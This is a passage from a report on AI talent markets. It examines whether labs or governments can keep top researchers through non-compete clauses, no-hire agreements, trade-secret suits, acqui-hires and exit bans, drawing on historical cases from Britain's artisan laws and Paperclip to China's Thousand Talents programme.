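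These attractions favoured OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, but not by enough to give them a corner. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta, 14 percent to OpenAI and 40 percent elsewhere. The Herfindahl index for these moves is about the same as for an even spread over eight employers if that 40 percent scattered widely, and higher if many of them chose the same few places. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hiring among the companies in Zeki's data fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, to the benefit of Anthropic and the French company Mistral.

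Anthropic may find recruiting harder from now on. In July 2026 it was worth almost $1 trillion and had not yet gone public, so new staff could hope for a quick gain when it did. But for their shares to double in value, the company would have to be worth about $2 trillion. A start-up can grow by a much larger percentage, and its founders own much more of it. If Silver kept a hypothetical 10% stake in Ineffable Intelligence, it would be worth about $510 million, or 17 years of a star researcher's pay at $30 million a year. A lab that wants to keep its most famous researchers is therefore bidding against investors as well as other labs.

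## Rules that stop researchers from leaving

Instead of matching every offer, a lab can try to make its researchers harder for rivals to hire. Companies do this with contracts and lawsuits, and some governments have refused to let particular people leave the country.

### Contracts that delay a move

A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set period. A long notice period, which the British call garden leave, has much the same effect. The employee is paid but does no work, and can't start another job until the period ends.

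Neither holds researchers permanently. But if Shlegeris is right that a frontier lab's private information is worth a head start of about two and a half months, most of the private information a researcher could take to a rival would be out of date after six months at home, though their research taste would lose much less of its value.

Whether a lab can use a non-compete clause to stop its researchers from joining a rival depends on where they work. California has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered clauses signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all have their headquarters there. California makes an exception when people sell a business and promise not to compete with the buyer. A lab that buys a start-up outright can therefore stop the founders from competing with it, which it can't do with people it hires.

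The United States has no general federal ban on non-compete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer protection agency, adopted one in April 2024, but a judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and chose to pursue individual employers instead. The rules therefore depend on state law, which varies widely. In 2025 Florida passed a law that lets employers hold some well-paid staff to non-competes for up to four years.

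British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable, meaning no wider than the employer needs to protect legitimate interests such as its secrets. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has used such clauses. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that people on projects such as Gemini often had six-month restrictions and that senior researchers could have a full year. Some spent the time on garden leave at full pay. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) noted that Google defended the terms as standard, while critics warned that they could push researchers abroad. In November 2025 the British government published options for reform, including a cap on how long such clauses can last and an outright ban.

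China's Labour Contract Law allows non-compete clauses of up to two years, but only for managers, senior technical staff and others who know confidential information. The employer must pay monthly compensation, which courts generally set at 30 percent of the person's former pay if the contract doesn't specify an amount. At that rate, keeping a researcher who earned $1 million a year out of the market for a year costs $300,000 in China, compared with $1 million on British garden leave.

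Researchers have left DeepMind despite its clauses. The paper on AlphaFold2, the version that made DeepMind's protein system famous, listed 29 authors, and Nolan reported that 13 of them had left by August 2026. More might have left without the clauses, or they might have left sooner.

### What happens when the law changes

In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that California's ban helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers could carry know-how from one firm to the next. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) used monthly survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry to check whether workers in Silicon Valley changed jobs more often. Living there raised the chance of changing employers in any given month by 0.8 percentage points, about 40 percent of the average rate.

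Computer workers elsewhere in California also changed employers more often than those in other states, as we would expect if the law matters. But the economists found no such difference in other industries, which the law also covers, so the ban can't be the whole explanation.

Michigan offers a cleaner test. In 1985 its legislature rewrote the state's antitrust law and, apparently by accident, repealed a ban on non-compete clauses. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to track when inventors changed employers, both in Michigan and in states that had kept their bans. After the repeal, Michigan inventors became about 8 percent less likely to move, relative to inventors in those states. The drop was largest among inventors with skills specific to their employer and among specialists in narrow technical fields. Most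 frontier AI researchers probably belong to at least one of these groups.

An 8 percent fall would do little to help someone corner the market. If 8 percent fewer of Anthropic's recent hires had left, its retention rate in SignalFire's data would have been 81.6 percent instead of 80. But the effect on researchers who have signed a clause must be larger, because the Michigan estimate also covers inventors who never signed one.

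Hawaii banned noncompete clauses for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang, Sakakibara and colleagues, 2022) found that these workers' mobility then rose by 11 percent and the pay of new hires by 4 percent. The effect was about the same size as in Michigan, where the law changed in the opposite direction in a different decade.

Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional Disadvantage?* that the change in Michigan's law also drove inventors to states that did not enforce non-compete clauses. The effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated more and whose patents had more influence, the people that anyone trying to corner talent would most want to keep.

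### Agreements not to hire

Employers can also keep staff by agreeing not to recruit from each other. In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm made such deals, many of them promises not to cold-call each other's employees. In 2007 Apple's Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer. Google promised to fire the recruiter within the hour.

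The Justice Department made the companies stop in 2010, and about 64,000 employees then had a claim for lost pay. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The judge rejected the other four companies' offer of $324.5 million as too low, then approved a $415 million settlement in 2015. Together, the settlements came to about $6,800 per employee before legal fees.

*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2021) estimates that the agreements lowered salaries at these companies by 5.6 percent. For an engineer on $120,000, that is $6,720 a year. The settlement therefore repaid roughly one year of lost salary, but the agreements had lasted several years, so the companies may well have saved more in salaries than they paid in the settlement.

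An agreement like this is nearly the opposite of a corner. It keeps researchers where they are by stopping the leading lab and its rivals from hiring each other's people. It would appeal most to labs that are content with their staff and tired of paying for counter-bids. The penalties are heavier now than they were in 2010. American prosecutors announced in 2016 that they would treat simple no-hire agreements as crimes, and in 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, partly for agreeing not to hire each other's staff.

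### Suing over secrets

A lab that can't stop a researcher from taking a new job can still sue over secrets the researcher takes along. A 2016 federal law lets a judge put conditions on the new job if there is evidence that the researcher threatens to misuse a former employer's secrets, but not merely because of what the researcher knows. Such a threat is easier to prove if the researcher downloaded files than if they only remember ideas, which leave no trace.

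xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, brought two prominent cases in 2025. In August it accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. So even in California, a trade-secret suit can work like a short non-compete clause. The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to hire its staff for their secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that complaint, because it described what former xAI employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI.

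A company with proof of copied files can win much more. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to found a start-up, which Uber then bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. A court later sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence.

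Lawsuits over what departing researchers take with them probably do more to limit what they take than to stop them from leaving. A researcher who takes only experience has much less to fear from these suits.

### Hiring most of a start-up

A lab can also license a start-up's technology and hire its leading staff, while the start-up survives as a separate company. Microsoft did this with the AI company Inflection in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million. It hired most of the staff, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of both Inflection and DeepMind. American companies have to notify the authorities before large mergers, but generally not before hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence. Such a deal can therefore go through without the review that buying the company would get.

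Competition authorities in Europe have begun to treat deals that move a team from one company to another as mergers. In September 2024, Britain's authority decided that Microsoft had acquired a business from Inflection, since the team and its know-how had moved together. It cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Germany's authority also called the deal a merger, but had no power to review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission took a similar view, then dropped the matter when the countries that had asked for a review withdrew their requests.

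None of them blocked the deal, but their reasoning would apply more strongly to a leading lab that absorbed one rival team after another. The lab could still hire the same researchers one at a time, which is harder to challenge. But it might then get less out of them, as the banks did from star analysts who moved without their colleagues.

The deals do not keep people either. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, and rehired its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to start it. Shazeer left again for OpenAI in June 2026, 22 months later.

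### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

States have tried to hold skilled workers for much longer than companies have. From 1718 to 1824, it was a crime in Britain to recruit artisans for work abroad. Adam Smith described the penalties in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A recruiter originally faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison for a first offence. Parliament later raised this to £500 for each worker and a year in prison. Artisans abroad who did not come home within six months of an official warning lost their property, their right to inherit and their status as British subjects.

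The law was hard to enforce, because a mechanic looked like any other passenger. Samuel Slater had been an apprentice in an English cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery. In 1789 he sailed to the United States posing as a farm labourer, having memorised the designs. By the end of 1790 he had machines running in Rhode Island. The merchant who hired him already owned copies of English machines, but nobody had got them to work properly. In 1799 another English mechanic, William Cockerill, began building textile machinery in what is now Belgium, and his family's business became one of the largest machine makers in Europe.

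The ban may still have slowed the technology's spread. Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so Rhode Island was about 19 years behind. War and a shortage of capital probably account for part of that delay. In 1824 Parliament repealed the law after a committee heard evidence that artisans were leaving anyway. It kept restrictions on the export of machinery until 1843.

Nobody in AI could hope for 19 years, and a border guard would have even more trouble recognising a valuable idea today.

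### How the United States held Qian Xuesen

A government can stop one well-known person from leaving more reliably than it can stop a whole profession. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and had applied for American citizenship. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist ties. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. For the next five years they kept him under surveillance and largely confined him to the Los Angeles area, as Chang recounts in *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995). One aim was to let his knowledge of secret projects go out of date.

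The US government let Qian Xuesen leave in 1955, during negotiations over Americans whom China was holding. He went on to lead China's missile programme, which launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the Navy, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Five years probably made much of his secret knowledge obsolete, but China mainly needed someone who could train engineers and organise a large programme, and he could do that as well in 1955 as in 1950. He had family in China and might have gone back even if the US government had left him alone, but after it locked him up, there was no chance he would stay willingly.

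More recently, the US government has restricted whom its people may work for rather than where they may go. Rules from October 2022 require Americans to get a licence before they help develop or make advanced chips in China. The rules resemble a non-compete clause enforced by the government, but they cover chips, not AI research.

### What is known about China's limits

China has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. In 2025 and 2026 it seems to have extended these restrictions to people at private AI companies. The official acts are narrower than what the press reports describe, and most of those reports rely on anonymous sources.

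One of the two most important official acts concerns Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on January 8, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. On April 27, an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Zhou calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under review rules from 2021 (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). By September, Manus was again operating independently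 under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

The other is a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which the government published on July 31, 2026 and brought into force on September 15. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets ministries stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no time limit, while the other exit bans in the article last from six months to three years. Article 6 requires the authorities to give the person written reasons, except where doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher could first hear of a ban at the airport.

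Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how far Article 4 goes. Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argue that it applies only after a violation, that the authorities may not hold anyone merely because of their job or employer, and that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approvals. The Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), reads the article as a clear legal basis for exit bans on national-security grounds even where nobody has broken a specific export rule. The wording favours Song and Guan, because the article refers to a citizen who "violates" regulations. But it also mentions "other regulations" without naming them, which leaves ministries considerable discretion.

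The Chinese government has played down the change. Its English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), does not mention technology. The country's internet regulator said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

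According to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says (2)* (2026), the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that officials had summoned two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. The officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) added that the two men could still travel within the country. The official decision on the takeover does not mention exit bans, so this account relies on press reports. It is unclear whether the founders can travel abroad now that they run their company again. Chinese authorities routinely impose exit bans on people they may investigate, according to Fortune (2026).

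For researchers who are not under investigation, the reports describe a gradual tightening of travel rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without forbidding it. Some AI engineers also had to report their travel plans. On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) noted that the two companies and the industry ministry did not comment, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

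The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says Bloomberg reported that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, and traces the practice to DeepSeek. But Bloomberg's article mentions employers holding passports only at state-owned companies, so the approval requirement is better supported than the confiscation of passports.

In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, pointed out that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reported that officials planned to add more people over time.

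These reports do not fit the new regulation well. Song and Guan say it does not allow officials to make people ask permission because of the work they do, and Article 4 does not mention families. If Bloomberg's sources are right, officials are relying on informal pressure or on an older law, which already lets ministries stop people from leaving if they may endanger national security. Nobody outside the government knows whether the list has a few dozen people on it or several thousand.

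### The cost in later recruiting

People often learn about limits on leaving an employer too late to turn the job down. Marx (2011), in *The Firm Strikes Back*, surveyed more than 1,000 engineers. Of those who had signed a non-compete clause, barely three in ten had heard about it with the job offer, and nearly half first saw it on or after their first day. This helps explain how employers can use the clauses without paying extra for them. The rise in Hawaiian pay after the ban suggests that employers there had done so.

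Star researchers, though, have lawyers and several offers to compare. A London lab that asks for a one-year non-compete is competing with San Francisco labs whose staff can change jobs the next day. Anyone who expects to move again within a few years will count that idle year against the London offer, even at full pay, because a year is a long time to be away from AI research. Trade-secret suits will probably put off fewer recruits, because people who don't plan to take files have little reason to worry about them.

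Limits on leaving a country do more harm, because they affect where people choose to start their careers. Bloomberg warned that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China for good and going abroad earlier. Suppose 30 of every 100 new graduates start their careers abroad, which is close to the share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who worked outside China in 2025, and another 7 would leave mid-career. A perfectly enforced exit limit keeps those 7. But if it also leads 8 more graduates to go abroad before they are important enough to be restricted, the country ends up with one fewer researcher than it would have had without the limit.

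A head count slightly undervalues the policy, because the 7 have proved their ability and the 8 have not. If each proven researcher is worth three average graduates, the limit is a net gain as long as fewer than 21 more people leave early. But the limit also discourages people from coming back. If 10 of the 30 would have returned with foreign experience and half of them now stay away, the country loses 5 of the most useful people it could have recruited.

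The Manus case gives founders abroad a reason to stay away from China. Xiao and Ji lived in Singapore, and the authorities could hold them only because they went to Beijing for a meeting. The next founder summoned this way may refuse to go, or may move family members and colleagues out of China before starting a company. Foreign recruits have less to fear from Article 4, which covers only Chinese citizens, but CISTEC warns that an existing law could keep foreigners who break export-control rules from leaving.

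Strict limits on leaving can work for a long time if the state applies them to nearly everyone. The Soviet Union kept most of its mathematicians until it collapsed. China can't easily copy that, because its AI researchers learn much from foreign universities, conferences and employers, and many of the best have worked abroad. Barring only a short list of researchers from leaving preserves most of those contacts, but young people can go before the state adds them to the list.

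In the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 figures, China kept more of its own graduates than in 2022. Those figures predate the approval requirements that Bloomberg reported, so they can't show any of these harms. If the limits are driving people away, the first sign should be a rise in the share of Chinese graduates who go abroad for their doctorates or first jobs.

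## What state recruitment of scientists has achieved

Limits on leaving can only keep the researchers a country already has. A country that wanted to corner the world's top researchers would also have to bring in people from abroad. Governments have brought in foreign scientists several times since the 1930s, sometimes by force, and historians and economists have studied what those scientists achieved.

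### Refugees from Nazi Germany

The United States gained many refugee scientists in the 1930s without trying hard. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) describes how refugees had to collect affidavits from American relatives and persuade unfriendly consuls to give them visas. Many universities and companies did not want to hire Jews. The chemical company DuPont turned down Carl Neuberg, whom some call the father of modern biochemistry, reportedly because he "looked" too Jewish. Britain was the first stop for many refugees, and Oxford and Cambridge were keen to employ the most prominent ones.

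Chemistry offers the best chance to measure the refugees' contribution, because chemists patent much of their work. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts between 1933 and 1941. Of those 93, 26 went to the United States, 26 to Britain, and more than 30 to other countries.

Moser and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. They studied 166 technology classes in which German chemists held American patents. In 60 of these, at least one patent belonged to a refugee who had come to the United States. The table shows how many patents American inventors received per class per year, excluding the refugees' own.

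| Technology classes | Before the dismissals | After the dismissals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patents by refugees | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| With patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

Patenting therefore grew by about 108 more patents a year in the refugees' classes than in the others. After adjusting for the age of each technology and a few other differences, the economists estimated the effect at 75 patents, or 31 percent of the average in the other classes.

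The refugees might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To account for this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for a career in America. This raised the estimate to 71 percent, perhaps because prejudice had kept the refugees out of the most promising fields. Allowing each class its own pre-1933 trend makes the estimates less precise and some of them smaller. An increase seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

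Newcomers to these fields produced the increase, while American inventors already working in them became slightly less likely to patent. About 35 percent more people entered the refugees' fields than otherwise would have, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with a refugee had 8 patents in these classes before 1933 and 568 afterwards.

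American mathematicians got no such boost from the Soviet émigrés of the 1990s, probably because departments and journals have limited room, while the patent office can grant a patent for every invention that qualifies.

The benefits were also slow to arrive. The effect on patenting was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, about two decades after the dismissals. A country that wants a strong chemical industry can wait that long, but benefits this slow are of little use in a race lasting a few years.

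### What the United States offered German specialists

After World War II, the American government sought out scientists, including the people who had built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Most of them had wanted to surrender to the Americans. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun came to the United States with about 120 members of his team, according to SpaceNews.

They were part of a much larger programme, later known as Paperclip. Between May 1945 and December 1952, 642 foreign specialists entered the United States under Paperclip and related schemes, as Hagmann (2023) recounts in *Physicists as reparations?*. These specialists worked on semiconductors, batteries, optics and clocks as well as rockets.

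The programme aimed both to use what the specialists knew ("exploitation") and to keep them away from other countries, above all the Soviet Union ("denial"). Denial became the more important aim as the Cold War began. In 1949, American officials listed Austrian scientists whose return to Austria they wanted to prevent "at all costs", because Vienna lay inside the Soviet zone. The list included the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli.

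Denial left the government responsible for people it had no use for. Editha Karl-Kroupa, an expert on the chemistry of radioactive elements, arrived in June 1953. Most government laboratories weren't interested in her or expected trouble getting her a security clearance, so officials wrote to more than 20 large companies on her behalf. She waited and went to interviews for over six months before she started work at Monsanto.

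The recruits earned much more than they could have in West Germany, but had little freedom at first. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer, came in 1947 without a valid visa and remained in military custody. An officer reported on his behaviour and investigators read his letters. In 1949 the army sent him under escort across the Canadian border at Niagara Falls so that he could re-enter legally. He became a citizen in 1954 and later ran a laboratory with 400 staff.

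Many of them stayed. Ziegler was one of the first 16 recruits to swear allegiance at the army's laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, and 11 of them, or 69 percent, still worked there about twenty years later. OpenAI, by comparison, had kept 67 percent of the people it had hired in the previous two years. The army's recruits probably had fewer alternatives, though some left for better pay. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, moved to a private company in 1952, where he invented a way to separate components on a chip, an important step towards the integrated circuit.

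### How the Soviet Union used its Germans

The Soviet Union also began with generous offers. Its agents slipped into the American zone and promised rocket engineers high pay, food and the chance to stay in Germany, but few accepted. The best-known exception was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's control system. He got a large house and $1,250 a month, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*.

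The promise that he could stay in Germany lasted about a year. Early on October 22, 1946, soldiers came to the specialists' homes and told them to pack. The Soviet government sent as many as 7,000 workers and relatives east on 92 trains. About 500 of them were rocket engineers and their families, and most of the rest came from the aircraft and nuclear industries.

Many of the rocket specialists lived behind barbed wire on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake about 200 miles from Moscow. They could leave only briefly and with an escort. They had schools and a tennis court, but they couldn't test their designs or work with anyone off the island. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, saw them as competitors. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, gave some of them jobs such as designing foundations for factory buildings.

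The armaments minister, Dmitry Ustinov, described the results to Stalin's security chief in *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria* (1951). By then 166 specialists were working on the island, accompanied by 289 family members. In 1947 they had helped to reconstruct the V-2's technical drawings, assemble ten of the rockets from German parts and carry out the first test flights. They later designed rockets with ranges of 800, 2,500 and 3,000 kilometres, but the Soviet Union did not build them. Ustinov concluded that the Germans were no longer much help because they had been cut off from modern science for so long, an isolation his own ministry had imposed.

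Historians disagree about how much the Soviet programme owed the Germans. Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer who had recruited Gröttrup, wrote that the R-7, the rocket that launched the first satellite, showed no sign of German work. Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, points out that its cone-like shape closely resembles one that Gröttrup's team had proposed. It seems fair to conclude, as Smithsonian magazine does, that the Germans' ideas influenced the Soviet engineers and sped up their work, though the Germans did not design the R-7.

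The American space programme owed far more to its German recruits than the Soviet one did. Von Braun's team launched the first American satellite and led the development of the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon. Yet the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in October 1957, almost four months before the United States.

The United States had captured Wernher von Braun's team of German rocket engineers, but in 1955 it gave the job of launching its first satellite to a Navy project instead. The Navy's rocket blew up on the launch pad in December 1957, and von Braun's team reached orbit eight weeks later. Denying German engineers to the Soviet Union had not worked either, because the Soviets had rocket engineers of their own and mainly needed the Germans to learn how the V-2 worked.

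### Grants to former Soviet scientists

The Soviet Union's collapse left its own scientists open to recruitment in the 1990s. Most research funding ended, and some scientists went for months without pay. The number of Russian scientists moving to the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s and stayed high for several years, according to a FREE Policy Brief (2014).

The largest early effort to keep the others in research came from a private donor, the financier George Soros. In 1993 his foundation gave $500, about a year's salary, to any scientist who applied and met a few simple conditions, mainly having published three papers in well-regarded journals since 1988. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, counts more than 28,000 recipients. The grants cost about $14 million in total, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates one star AI researcher earns in a year.

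The rule about papers made it possible to measure the money's effect. A physicist with two papers from 1992 and one earlier paper qualified if the earlier one came out in 1988, while an otherwise similar physicist whose earlier paper came out in 1987 did not. An earlier version of *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compared scientists on either side of this cutoff.

Scientists just below the cutoff published about 3.5 papers from 1994 to 2002, and the grant added 4.8 more. It also raised the chance that a scientist was still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a baseline of 50 percent. Ganguli calculates that the foundation paid about $100 for each extra paper. These figures apply to scientists who only just qualified, so they don't show how the grant affected the best ones.

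The grant's effect on emigration was less consistent. It reduced the share who moved abroad by 32 percentage points among Moscow scientists who kept publishing, but had no clear effect overall. The foundation gave another $1,000 to teams led by about 2,000 top scientists. These leaders became 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate, probably because the money kept them productive enough to get foreign offers. Government support that improves researchers' work can therefore also make them more attractive to other countries.

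Small grants worked because the scientists had few other options. In Moscow, which had better-paid jobs and other sources of funding, the grant had no measurable effect on whether people stayed in science. A government can recruit cheaply when a rival's funding collapses, but it would have to pay vastly more to change the minds of frontier AI researchers, who have far better alternatives than Moscow's scientists did in 1993.

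### China's Young Thousand Talents programme

China has run the largest recent campaign to bring scientists home. Its Thousand Talents Plan began in 2008 and attracted more than 7,600 people from abroad, most of them Chinese. Many senior recruits kept their jobs in the United States and worked in China part-time.

A branch for younger scientists, Young Thousand Talents, required them to move to China and work there full-time. Candidates had to be under 40 and have research experience at a good foreign institution. A Chinese university or institute had to nominate each candidate, and a panel of experts then made a shortlist. Recruits received a bonus of 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and could apply for 1–3 million yuan for research, on top of a salary meant to compete with American ones.

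From 2011 to 2017 the programme had 16,190 applicants and selected 3,589 of them, according to *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022). About 86 percent of those selected took up the post. The government spent about $750 million on the whole Thousand Talents Plan, or roughly $100,000 per recruit. Most researchers at frontier AI labs earn about ten times that a year.

Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* noted that few foreigners came, although the programme was open to them. Nearly two-fifths of the recruits had taken their doctorate in China and then gone abroad for a few years, and the programme's main effect on them was to bring them home sooner.

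### Who came back, and what they published

*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compared early recruits with people who had turned the programme down. It covered 339 who returned and 73 who refused, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says*. The figures in the table come from *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

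| Before the offer | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Rank among young US-based scientists with Chinese surnames | top 15% | top 10% |

The difference in jobs is far larger than the modest difference in papers. China attracted able people who were still working in someone else's laboratory, while those who already had their own generally stayed where they were. The best researchers also disliked administrative interference in China, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*.

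Shi and colleagues then matched each returnee with a scientist who had stayed abroad. The two had finished their doctorates at the same university, in the same field and at about the same time, and had similar early publications. Over the next seven years, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than their matches. They were last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory, on 2.4 times as many papers.

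Most of this advantage seems to come from money and staff. Among scientists with similar funding and team sizes, the 27 percent gain was considerably smaller, and the ratio for last-author papers fell from 2.4 to 1.4. The programme provided that money and staff, so these results don't mean it failed. But a state that paid for similar laboratories without recruiting anyone from abroad might have got much of the same benefit.

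The returnees did best in fields that need expensive equipment, such as chemistry and the life sciences, and had no such advantage in mathematics or theoretical physics. Frontier AI research is more like chemistry than mathematics because it needs so much compute. A government with plenty of compute might therefore attract good young researchers who can't get enough of it elsewhere. Leading researchers at frontier labs already have it, so they resemble the scientists who turned China down.

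### Effects on local colleagues

A recruit can also help or hurt the people already working in a department. *Bootstrapping Science?*, a study of this effect in China, has had three versions with different results. The first (Draca, Ash and colleagues, 2021) found that local scientists published less after a recruit arrived. The 2022 version found that they published more, and the latest (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found a small gain in the number of papers but not in citations.

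| Version | Recruits' own output | Output of local colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | large rise | about 2% lower |
| July 2022 | fell for three years, then recovered; no net change over six years | higher, by about 0.6 papers each in the long run |
| April 2024 | same fall and recovery | about 0.1 papers a year higher (2–3%); no change when weighted by citations |

The most likely reason for the changes is that the economists changed the comparison group. From 2022 they matched each recruit with a similar scientist who did not join, considering the trend in output as well as its average level. Scientists whose output is already rising are more likely to win a place, so a comparison that ignores the trend overstates the programme's effect by including growth that would have happened anyway.

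The recruits also made their departments slightly more attractive. In the 2024 version, scientists who joined a department after a recruit were 5–15 percent more productive than earlier joiners. North American biology departments that hired a star showed the same pattern, but much more strongly. Good Chinese departments grew, partly at the expense of others, but Ash and colleagues found no sign that the programme changed the overall growth of Chinese science.

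A broader study by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou (2026) is more favourable. It covered everyone with a Chinese name who moved from a foreign institution to a Chinese one and published in elite journals, whether or not a talent programme had recruited them. Their number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. Local scientists who wrote a paper with a returnee improved their citation scores by about 8 percent that year and 15 percent three years later. The local scientists had already worked with people abroad, so the gain probably did not come only from having an international co-author.

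Ru and colleagues also found that one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17 percent rise in citation scores among scientists who had never worked with a returnee. Returnees can't have caused all of that rise, because at that rate ten of them would make their colleagues' scores almost five times as high (1.17¹⁰ ≈ 4.8). Improving institutions probably attract more returnees. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, with little or nothing in the life sciences.

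Scientists chose whether to return to China, and universities chose whom to put forward, so the Chinese studies had no equivalent of the Soros cutoff, where a paper's date determined who got the money. The findings on recruits' output and on co-authors come from comparing similar people over time, which gives reasonable but imperfect evidence of cause. The 17 percent figure is only an association. The Chinese results are therefore weaker evidence than Ganguli's on grants or Moser and colleagues' on the refugees, whose dismissal had nothing to do with American industry.

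Returnees also explain only part of China's rise. In *The rise of China in academic research*, Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov credit a national science plan from 2006, before either talent programme existed. Udesky (2026) reported in *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad* that most of the country's elite researchers had spent their whole careers in China.

### The American response

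The US government came to see the Thousand Talents Plan as a way to take American research to China. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics involved only a failure to tell universities or funding agencies about work in China, not stolen secrets.

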